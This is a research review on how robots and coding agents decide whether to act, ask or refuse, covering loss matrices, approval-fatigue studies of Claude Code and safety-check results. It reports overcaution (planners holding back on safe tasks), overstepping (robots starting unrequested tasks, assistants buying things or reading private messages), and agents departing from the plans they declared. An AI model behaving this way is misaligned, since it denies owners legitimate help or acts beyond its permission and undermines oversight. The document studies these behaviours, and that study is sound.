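| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix gives a needless question a penalty of 1 and carrying out an unsafe instruction a penalty of 20. Asking about an unsafe instruction gets a penalty of 2 because, although the robot has done no harm yet, the person may insist and the robot may give in. These values are Derner's own judgement, and whoever runs the robot can replace them.

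The matrix determines how sure the robot must be before it acts. Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and let p be the probability that it is clear. Acting has an expected loss of 20(1 - p), and asking has an expected loss of p + 2(1 - p). Acting is better when 18(1 - p) < p, so p must be above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has an expected loss of 4p, which is lower than the loss from asking only when p is below 2/5. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

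| The instruction is clear or else... | Act if the chance that it is clear is above | Refuse if that chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | 5/6 (83%) | never |
| infeasible | 2/3 (67%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| unsafe | 18/19 (95%) | 2/5 (40%) |

The robot can try an instruction that may be infeasible even when its confidence is fairly low, because a failed attempt, such as searching for a missing mug, does little harm. When the only doubt is what the owner meant, it never refuses, because refusing is worse than asking whether the instruction turns out to be clear or ambiguous.

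If all four conditions are possible, the robot acts when

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

and refuses when

4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3.

Otherwise the robot asks. A designer who thinks 20 is too low for an unsafe action can raise it to 100, which changes the 18 in the first formula to 98. The second formula stays the same, so the more cautious robot asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often.

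### Heating the soup

Suppose the owner says, "Heat up the soup." The robot puts an 80% probability on the instruction being clear. There may be two soups in the fridge (10%), no soup left (5%) or a metal rim on the bowl, which would make it dangerous to microwave (5%). Each cell below is a loss from the matrix multiplied by its probability:

| Response | Clear (80%) | Ambiguous (10%) | Infeasible (5%) | Unsafe (5%) | Expected loss |
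|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Ask | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Refuse | 3.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |

The robot asks. More than half of the expected loss from acting comes from the 5% chance of danger.

If the robot first looks in the fridge and examines the bowl, the probabilities might change to 94%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The expected loss is then 0.41 for acting, 0.98 for asking and 3.85 for refusing, so the robot heats the soup. A robot that considered only the most likely condition would have acted both times.

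The case of the passport under the heap of papers doesn't fit any of the four conditions well. "Throw out everything on the kitchen table" is clear and feasible, and the household safety rules in Derner's tests allow disposal that the owner has authorised. A designer could add a fifth column for instructions the owner would regret. But if acting in that column also had a loss of 20, and one heap in 500 hid something important, the expected loss would be only 0.04 for acting and about 1 for asking. The robot would ask only if the designer rated the hidden loss as about 500 times as bad as a needless question. That seems about right for a passport, which suggests that a single figure for all serious mistakes is too crude. The existing "unsafe" column has the same problem, because it assigns a loss of 20 to both a scorched worktop and a burnt child.

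### When a question is worth its cost

A question costs the owner some time, but it lets the robot decide again with more information. Derner proves that asking is the best choice exactly when

q + Σ p(c) × κ(c) < the expected loss from acting or refusing now, whichever is lower.

Here q is the loss from the question itself, p(c) is the probability of condition c, and κ(c) is the average loss from the robot's decision after the reply. If the robot always decided correctly after a reply, κ would be zero and the total loss from asking would be 1 in every condition. Before the robot looks in the fridge, that is less than the 1.65 it expects to lose by acting. After it looks, even a perfect answer could reduce its expected loss by only 0.41, so the question isn't worth asking.

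Under the formula, the 2 in the "unsafe" column is the loss of 1 for asking, plus a one in 20 chance of a loss of 20 if the robot carries out an unsafe instruction after the person confirms it. The 0 in the "ambiguous" column is an exception to the formula, because the matrix assigns no loss to a question that was needed.

CATWAY allows one question per instruction. After the reply, the robot estimates the probabilities again, but it can then only act or refuse, so it needs less certainty to act. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot now acts when the probability that it is clear is above 83%, instead of 95%. Suppose the owner's reply about the soup added no information, and the estimates stayed at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Acting would still have an expected loss of 1.65 and refusing 3.50, so the robot would heat soup that it had been too unsure to heat before asking. An uninformative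 reply therefore has the same effect as permission, which is one more reason for the robot to ask about its specific doubt ("Does this bowl have a metal rim?").

Derner also tried a version that estimated κ from practice exchanges instead of using the fixed "ask" row. The loss per household instruction, including every question and the decisions after it, was 0.637 for this version and 0.615 for the fixed row. In the other robot settings, the losses were 0.348 and 0.352, respectively. Looking ahead to the second decision therefore made little difference.

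### Why ten identical answers are weak evidence

Since many commercial models no longer provide probabilities, CATWAY builds them from the model's written answers. It asks the model the same multiple-choice question ten times, with the four conditions as the options and some randomness in its answers. It also asks the model once to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, each from 0 to 1.

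The simplest way to use the ten answers is to count them as votes:

P(condition) = (votes for it + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

The small number ν leaves some probability for conditions that got no votes, and the designer fits it to instructions with known labels. Suppose all ten answers are "clear". If ν is 0.5, the instruction has an 87.5% probability of being clear and about 4% for each of the other conditions. Acting then has an expected loss of 1.17 and asking has an expected loss of 1, so the robot asks. If ν is 0.4, the expected loss of acting falls to 0.97 while that of asking stays at 1, so the robot acts. The two losses are equal when ν is 5/12, or about 0.417.

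This matters because the models gave the same answer all ten times for most of the instructions used for fitting (74% to 98%, depending on the model). How the robot treated most clear instructions therefore depended on whether the fitted number was above or below 0.417. It was above in two of the six model set-ups (0.56 and 0.45), and with those set-ups a robot that relied on the votes alone never carried out a clear instruction in any of the tests.

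One of those two set-ups was Google's Gemma 4 without a reasoning step. On household instructions, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, although some of the labels may be disputable. In two new robot settings, all 42 were right. The votes looked identical in both cases, so the robot could not tell from them how far to trust the model. Ten answers from one model are much less informative than ten independent opinions, because a model that misses the metal rim once will probably miss it every time.

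The ratings can vary even when the votes are all the same. For example, a model might answer "clear" ten times but rate the risk at 0.4. CATWAY combines the votes and ratings with logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each. Derner fitted it to 432 household instructions. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, adding the ratings to the votes cut the average loss in the new settings from 0.254 to 0.028. Leaving out the votes instead raised CATWAY's average loss across the six set-ups from 0.25 to 0.48 on the household instructions used for fitting.

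### Results in the home and elsewhere

Derner tested three small, inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. Each ran with and without a short reasoning step, which made six set-ups. The household test had 441 instructions, some from AmbiK, the kitchen test that KnowNo had failed. Derner then tested CATWAY, without refitting it, on 181 instructions for a factory assembly arm and an indoor delivery robot, and on 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation test written by other researchers.

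One comparison method, the direct prompt, asked the model for a single word: execute, ask or refuse. Another prompt also stated the costs in the loss matrix. A third method applied conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind KnowNo, to the ten votes. These are the averages over the six set-ups:

| | CATWAY | Conformal rule | Prompt stating the costs | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
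| Model answers needed per decision | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss per household instruction | 0.277 | 0.399 | 0.573 | 0.827 |
| Loss per factory or delivery instruction | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.173 | 0.308 |
| Loss per TRUST-NAV instruction | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.187 | 0.402 |
| Household instructions it asked about | 29% | 19% | 18% | 23% |
| Clear household instructions it carried out | 72% | 86% | 91% | 92% |

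In the household test, CATWAY's loss was about a third of the direct prompt's and half that of the prompt that stated the costs. The difference from both prompts was statistically significant in all six set-ups. On each test outside the home, CATWAY was significantly better than the prompt that stated the costs in only two of the six set-ups. That prompt may be the more sensible choice for a model that follows stated costs well, because it needs only one model answer, compared with eleven for CATWAY.

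CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six set-ups. It refused immediately in 849 of the 852 decisions and asked in the other three. In those three cases, a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead", and the robot still didn't act. This is encouraging, but three cases are very little evidence about how the robot responds to an insistent owner. Zero failures in 142 instructions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.1% for any one set-up.

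With the direct prompt, the models were almost as safe, carrying out one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions. They evidently recognised most of the hazards without CATWAY, so nearly all of CATWAY's advantage over the direct prompt comes from ambiguous and infeasible instructions. Handling those instructions better is still useful to an owner, but it is a different benefit from preventing injuries.

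### What the owner pays for it

If an owner gave 20 clear instructions a day, CATWAY would question or refuse five or six of them, and the direct prompt one or two. Derner's matrix counts these questions and refusals as losses, and CATWAY still has the lower average loss. But only 41% of the household test instructions were clear, and the share is probably much higher in an ordinary home.

The published figures suggest that CATWAY loses less on average than the direct prompt only if more than about 16% of the owner's instructions are ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. This rough estimate assumes that whenever either method failed to carry out a clear instruction, it asked a question instead of refusing. CATWAY then loses 0.28 per clear instruction and the direct prompt 0.08. On all other instructions, CATWAY loses about 0.27 and the direct prompt about 1.36. Some of the direct prompt's failures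 were presumably refusals, which lose 4 each, so the true threshold could be lower. Fitting CATWAY to a realistic mix of instructions should also make it ask fewer questions. Even so, a designer should find out how often a household's instructions are unclear before accepting this many questions.

CATWAY's advantage over the conformal rule also disappeared outside the home. In the factory, delivery and TRUST-NAV tests, CATWAY did not differ significantly from that rule or from a simpler one that acts on the most likely condition if its probability passes a fixed threshold. The main reason to use the loss matrix in a new setting is therefore that people can read it and change it without refitting anything.

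Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the household instructions set aside for fitting. However, he defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, which could have favoured CATWAY. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft many of the instructions and labels, and Derner alone checked them. The tests covered only decisions about written instructions, and no robot, real or simulated, carried out the plans. A text description that already mentions the metal rim also removes much of the difficulty of a real kitchen.

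### A daily limit on questions

CATWAY applies the same penalty to every question, but an owner may mind the tenth question of the day far more than the first. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, May 2026) gives a household robot a daily limit on questions and lets it learn when to ask them.

The PACT robot doesn't wait for an instruction. It watches what a person is doing, looks up what it has learned on earlier days and tries to help. At each step, it does the following:

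1. It lists what the person may be trying to achieve, such as making breakfast, and decides whether to ask about that.
2. It lists the specific things that would help, such as fetching a bowl, and decides whether to ask about those.
3. It acts, then records the outcome and any answers for later days.

Each question uses up one unit of the budget. When none is left, the robot has to act on its best guess.

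In the main version, the robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries different choices and adjusts to the scores they receive. Let c be the cost of a question:

| | Question was needed | Question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 - c | -c |
| Robot doesn't ask | -1 | 1 |

Another version uses a threshold much like those in CATWAY. The robot asks when its estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake. If a mistake is five times as bad as a question, the robot asks when that probability is above 20%.

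He and colleagues tested PACT in five simulated homes with ten simulated people, each with a personality and daily routines. In some trials the robot spent five days with one person, and in others it rotated between three people over nine days, with each day divided into 12 hourly steps. The versions that could ask questions generally understood people's goals and needs better than those that couldn't. The difference was clearest when the robot saw only a video of the person's first task and had to work out what else would help.

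Asking more questions did not always lead to better help. A language model given two worked examples in its prompt asked the most questions and often chose the right task, but it was weaker at identifying the person's overall goal. The reinforcement learning and threshold versions were about as accurate with fewer questions. They often asked many questions at first and fewer later, once they had a record of the person's habits. This pattern is reasonable for an owner, because the early answers keep saving time for as long as the habits last.

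To compare the versions, He and colleagues use a score called Clarification Utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This score penalizes questions heavily. A robot that never asks and gives the right help 60% of the time scores 0.60. If it asked a question at every second step and its accuracy rose to 80%, its score would fall to 0.53. It would need 90% accuracy to get back to 0.60. The score also gives every mistake the same weight, so it doesn't measure whether the robot asked when a mistake would have been serious.

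A fixed limit on questions has a similar weakness. A robot that uses its last question on which mug to fetch would have to guess about the heap of papers an hour later, because PACT has no option to refuse. One solution would be to exempt questions about serious or irreversible harm from the limit. Another would be to raise the penalties in the "ask" row of CATWAY's matrix as the day goes on. If they double, a robot deciding whether an instruction is clear or unsafe asks only when the chance that it is clear is between 67% and 89%, instead of between 40% and 95%. If they triple, the robot stops asking in such cases, refuses when that chance is below 83%, and otherwise acts. Fewer questions would therefore mean more refusals as well as more action without checking, which is safer than having the robot guess every time.

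### Letting the owner correct the robot afterwards

A robot can also do without questions if its mistakes are easy to reverse. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, September 2026) describes GAP, a system that receives no instructions and asks nothing. It moves household objects to where it expects the person to need them, and learns from which moves the person undoes.

GAP first uses a language model to group the person's past movements of objects into activities such as "cereal breakfast". For each activity, it builds a map of the usual steps and their timing. During the day, it keeps many guesses about the current activity and updates them whenever the person moves something. A separate model predicts which activity will come next. GAP then takes the helpful moves with an estimated probability above 10% and ranks them by timing, whether earlier steps are complete, and how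 often the person has accepted similar help. If the person puts an object back, GAP becomes less likely to repeat that move the same day.

A 10% threshold would be reckless for throwing things away, but it can make sense for putting a bowl on the table, because the person can move the bowl back if the guess is wrong.

Patel and Chernova tested GAP in three simulated households. A language model played the person and could accept each move, undo it or take the object somewhere else. They also used a scripted person who followed the original routine and moved objects only when needed. The table shows the net share of the person's usual actions that each robot saved, after subtracting the extra work of undoing its mistakes:

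| Robot | Person played by a language model | Scripted person |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO (earlier method) | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK (earlier method) | -159.9% | 20.3% |
| Robot that knows the person's next moves | 44.4% | 51.3% |

On recorded routines, where nobody could react to the robot, the earlier methods STREAK and SLaTe-PRO both scored above 0.6 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. When a language model played the person and could react, their scores fell to between 0.002 and 0.296. A misplaced object put the home in a state that these methods had not learned to handle, which led to more mistakes. In this simulation, STREAK created about 160 extra actions for every 100 the person would normally have taken.

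GAP's savings also leave out some of the trouble it caused. When a language model played the person, 11.7% of the person's usual actions became harder because an object was not where they expected it. Patel and Chernova report this figure separately because how much this matters depends on the task and the person. Someone looking for a bowl on the wrong shelf might have preferred to be asked where it should go.

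The study gives every ordinary action the same penalty and includes only actions the person can undo. Patel and Chernova list the burden of answering questions and the difference between reversible and irreversible actions among the problems that still need work. A household robot could reasonably use GAP's approach for bowls and remote controls, but it would need something closer to CATWAY before throwing anything away.

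## Robot control models that start moving without a valid instruction

CATWAY and the other planning methods rely on the robot staying still until its planner sends a command. It will do so if each skill runs only when other software calls it. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns images and an instruction into one short burst of movement after another. These robots may have no separate step for deciding whether to act.

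Engineers usually train a vision-language-action (VLA) model to copy demonstrations. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some teams also delete the moments when the robot is stationary. The training data therefore contains no examples of a robot staying still because it has nothing to do. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what such models do when the instruction is missing, meaningless or impossible.

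### Two hundred episodes in a simulated kitchen

The researchers tested six trained models from five families in one simulated kitchen, which had a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, cream cheese, a cabinet, a stove and a wine rack. The models had learned ten tasks there, such as putting the bowl on the plate or turning on the stove. Each model ran 200 episodes for each type of instruction, using the same 200 starting arrangements so that only the wording changed. They counted an episode as a "non-start" if the robot completed nothing, touched nothing and kept its arm within 5 cm of where it began.

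With an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", there was not a single non-start. Most of the models often went on to complete one of the ten tasks:

| Model | Completed the task it was given | Completed some task with no instruction | ...with "do something" | ...with "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
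| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it still moved when given no instruction. Its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 such episodes.

Each model had one or two tasks that it defaulted to. With no instruction, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes, and the researchers' version of GR00T turned on the stove in 45. The usual scoring method would miss this because it counts only whether the robot completed the one task assigned to the episode. By that measure, the same GR00T model scored 6.5% with an empty instruction, which makes it look as if the robot hardly did anything.

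The researchers also tested the two GR00T versions with objects arranged for one task and an instruction from another. The robots followed the instruction in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, so the words usually determined which task they did. They still started moving in all 400 episodes when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of them. When the instruction named absent objects, the researchers' version did an unrequested task in 63.5% of episodes.

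Jang and colleagues tested robots only in simulation, included no hazardous tasks and measured no harm. Their rates show how often a robot does something nobody asked for, not how often it would hurt someone, although lighting a stove unasked would be dangerous in most homes. The results for impossible and wrong-task instructions come from only two versions of the same design. With no instruction, the same arrangement led to the same outcome under two random seeds only 47% to 65% of the time, so an owner couldn't conclude much from one harmless trial.

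### Why the scene can be enough

In many training sets, the picture predicts the right movement almost as well as the words do. If every demonstration with a soup tin and a basket ends with the tin in the basket, a network can ignore the instruction and still copy the demonstrations perfectly. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls this a vision shortcut and reports that all the VLAs it tested still performed well on a standard set of simulated tasks without the instruction.

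The ten tasks in the kitchen experiment shared one layout, so the models had to use the words to tell which task to do. Nothing in training taught them that they should not move in response to some words. This would explain why they followed valid instructions well but returned to a familiar task when the words were useless.

A model can represent an instruction correctly and still not follow it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that researchers could identify the object named in the instruction from the model's internal activity even when the robot reached for a different one. The instruction only weakly influenced the movement, and the model's attention stayed on the object it had learned to pick up in that scene.

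The controller in *Premover* (2026) is designed to start moving before the instruction is complete, once the words so far seem sufficient, and to adjust as more arrive. This saves time, but an owner who says "Throw out the papers, but keep the passport" needs the robot to wait for the second half.

### Trying to suppress the start

Start suppression means adding something to or around a VLA to keep the robot still when it has no task it can carry out. Jang and colleagues tried three methods.

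The simplest attempted fix was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. This didn't make any model hold still. Three models completed more unrequested tasks, and SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The models seem to have treated the sentence as more information about which task to do.

A similar prompt works much better on a planner. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave planners 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline because they were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 questioned or declined only 16.5% of them. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, a prompt explicitly allowing it to hold back raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8%. The test included no instructions that the planner should simply have followed, so it doesn't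 measure how often the new prompt would stop the planner from following those.

Another method was a gate that compares the opening movements the VLA proposes for the instruction with those it proposes for an empty one. If they differ by no more than the model's normal random variation, the gate treats the instruction as having had no effect and holds the arm still. With five of the six models, it stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions and blocked no more than 5% of ordinary ones.

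The gate failed on π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of ordinary instructions. These included many requests to put the bowl on the plate, which π0.5 tends to do without being told. The gate only passes instructions that change the robot's opening movement enough, so it can block a valid instruction to do what the robot would have done anyway. The researchers didn't test the gate on impossible instructions, but "paint the cabinet red" could well change the opening movement enough to pass.

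They also retrained GR00T, replacing about 15% of the instructions with blank, neutral or random text and making "hold still" the correct response. Across 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the three retrained models completed no tasks and almost never touched anything, but their arms often drifted. One model kept the drift within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes for every such input, while another did so in only 1% of episodes for some of them. The models had learned to recognize non-instructions but not to check whether a task was possible. When an instruction named an absent object, all three moved every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

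### What a command interlock leaves unsolved

A command interlock blocks all movement unless an instruction is present. It needs no training and no threshold, so it is probably the first thing an engineer would try. Jang and colleagues calculated from episodes they had already recorded that an interlock would have stopped the robots from completing any task with an empty instruction, including all 188 that π0.5 completed. If a person types or confirms every command, the interlock solves the missing-instruction problem.

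The interlock doesn't check what the instruction says. Given "xxx", which might stand for garbled speech, π0.5 would still have completed 173 tasks in 200 episodes. A sentence from a nearby conversation or an impossible request would also pass. The interlock runs once, when the command arrives, and the robot may then act for minutes.

Where engineers put the interlock also matters. LeRobot, a robotics software library, by default replaces an empty instruction to GR00T with "Perform the task." An interlock placed after that replacement would never detect an empty instruction.

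### Whether planners notice a hazard in time

A planner could supply the judgement that an interlock lacks, but only if it detects the danger. Many household hazards appear partway through a harmless task. A robot told to put an apple on a plate may not detect that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 such risks.

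The test checks whether the planner takes a precaution and whether it does so at the right time. Wiping the plate after putting the apple on it counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks fine. About a quarter of the precautions, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before lighting it, must come before the risky step, and the rest, such as turning the stove off, must come after it.

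| Planner | Safety prompt | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| | Identify the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| | Exact precautions supplied | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
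| | Identify the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| | Exact precautions supplied | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

The planners were much better at cleaning up after a risky step than at preparing for one. They took nearly all the precautions when the prompt told them exactly what to do, so their main weakness was failing to notice hazards. Asking them to identify risks first helped them notice more, but GPT-4o then finished far fewer tasks.

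Newer models did no better without a safety prompt. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* that GPT-5.2 completed 28.0% of the IS-Bench tasks safely and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.8%. When prompted to reason about safety at every step, they completed 45.3% and 46.0% safely.

Sima and colleagues got a better result with a system that keeps a record of objects even when they are out of view, so it doesn't lose track of a running tap. The system compares the planner's next intended action with a set of safety rules and adds advice only when a rule applies. For example, a dirty plate triggers no warning until the robot is about to put food on it. With this system, GPT-4o completed 66.2% of tasks safely, up from 35.3%, and its overall success rate rose slightly.

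The latest planners, by contrast, often hold back on tasks they could do safely. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models choose between proceeding, refusing, asking, proceeding with safeguards, recovering from a failure and calling a person. A decision counted as correct only if the model also identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores, 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it held back on 49.2% of the single-image tasks and 42.1% of the sequence tasks that it could have carried out safely as asked. The scenes came from a video generator, so these rates may differ in a real kitchen. Even so, a robot could combine a planner that hesitates too often with a VLA that starts moving without a valid instruction.

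### Making the movement depend on the check

Suppose a planner using CATWAY is told "Throw out everything on the kitchen table" and decides to ask whether to throw out the passport. If the software sends the VLA an empty instruction while it waits for the answer, the robot may start clearing the table. The planner's check protects the owner only if the robot cannot start moving until the check is complete.

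One way to prevent a robot from moving without a valid instruction is to keep its motors locked until the planner approves a specific task in the current scene. No other text should unlock them, and the approval should expire when the task ends or the scene changes. Because the lock is outside the VLA, engineers can test it separately. Jang and colleagues would go further and have the VLA itself output, for every input, what it is about to do and whether it should start. They propose this as a research direction and haven't built it.

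Engineers also have to decide what a robot's gripper should do while the robot is locked. The gate in the kitchen experiment held the arm still with the gripper open. This is harmless at the start of an episode, but a robot already carrying a pan would drop it.

A robot can still move unsafely after someone approves the right task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, cites tests of tabletop control models that succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes. The robot therefore needs checks while it moves as well as before it starts.

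### What people want to know before trusting a robot

In a February 2026 study, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked what people need to know before they let a robot try an unfamiliar task. They recruited 112 people online and 14 in person. The online participants saw real test results for 16 tasks, mostly kitchen chores, with different combinations of information. Most found each kind useful:

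| Information | Found it useful |
|---|---|
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Robot's estimate of its chance of success | 79% |
| How the robot failed at a similar task | 71% |
| Robot's estimate of how it might fail | 63% |

People wanted both real records and estimates. They also asked how fast and strong the robot was, how serious a failure could be and whether the robot could recover from one. One person who watched the robot in person wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone". Only the robot's estimated chance of success significantly improved people's predictions, and they were still right only 61.9% of the time.

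The study presented actual test results as the robot's own estimates, so they were more accurate than a real robot's estimates might be. They also covered only tasks that someone had requested. π0.5 had a 96% success rate on requested tasks in the simulated kitchen, but it completed a task almost as often when nobody had asked for one. An owner deciding whether to leave a robot switched on near a stove would need to know both rates.

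## Claude Code: what happens when people are asked to approve every action

The motor lock proposed for robots opens when a planner approves a task, but a designer could have the owner approve each action instead. The best evidence on how people cope with approving every action comes from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits software.

### A request before every change

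At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval before changing a file, using the network or running a command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions exceptions for a few harmless commands, such as one that only displays a file. The program around the language model produces the approval requests, so the model can't skip them.

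The design relied on users being able to judge each request, and most were developers, who know what a delete command does, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were approving 93% of requests by March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August.

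By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had either turned approval requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. These figures are more informative than the 97% approval rate, which doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that many were harmless.

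Some requests were also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had let every action through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

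In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

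Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make people much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without looking.

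Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. A survey can't show that inspecting diffs made them more careful, but a diff does give people something definite to check.

### Why people examine a plan but not its steps

Claude Code can also read the files and propose a plan, then wait for the user's response before changing any code. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

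Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the kinds of mistake developers look for may account for much of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a poor approach and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Unlike a single command, a plan shows misunderstandings and poor approaches in ordinary language, before the agent has spent an hour on them.

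Rejecting a plan is also more useful to the user than refusing a command. Refusing a command stops work the user wants done, usually for no visible benefit. When rejecting a plan, the user can choose to keep planning and tell the agent what to change, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Many of the 39% were therefore probably revisions ("use the existing database") rather than refusals for safety reasons.

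So the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan, and the plan may not mention that step. An agent can also declare one plan and then depart from it, which *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". Approving a plan is a good way to settle the direction of the work, but a drastic step still needs its own check when the agent reaches it. Developers seem to want both kinds of check. In the survey, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

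### One dangerous command among many

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one confirmation request. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

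The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic check, in which a second language model decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only what the check let through, they would have stopped 6 of the remaining 116 commands, so their review would have added almost no protection in this test.

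Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed level. Part of that decline may have arisen because people who approve quickly get through more requests, so they were more likely to reach 50. But even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh.

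The test may make people look worse than they are at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default. And the share of dangerous commands caught doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still missed 11%.

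People were much more alert in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every request described the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond what they had asked for. They also distinguished between actions, with 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approving a public post announcing that they were travelling.

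Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were out of bounds, and they could understand all of them. Any of these differences could explain why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. But the overreach was milder than a clearly dangerous command, which makes their performance more impressive.

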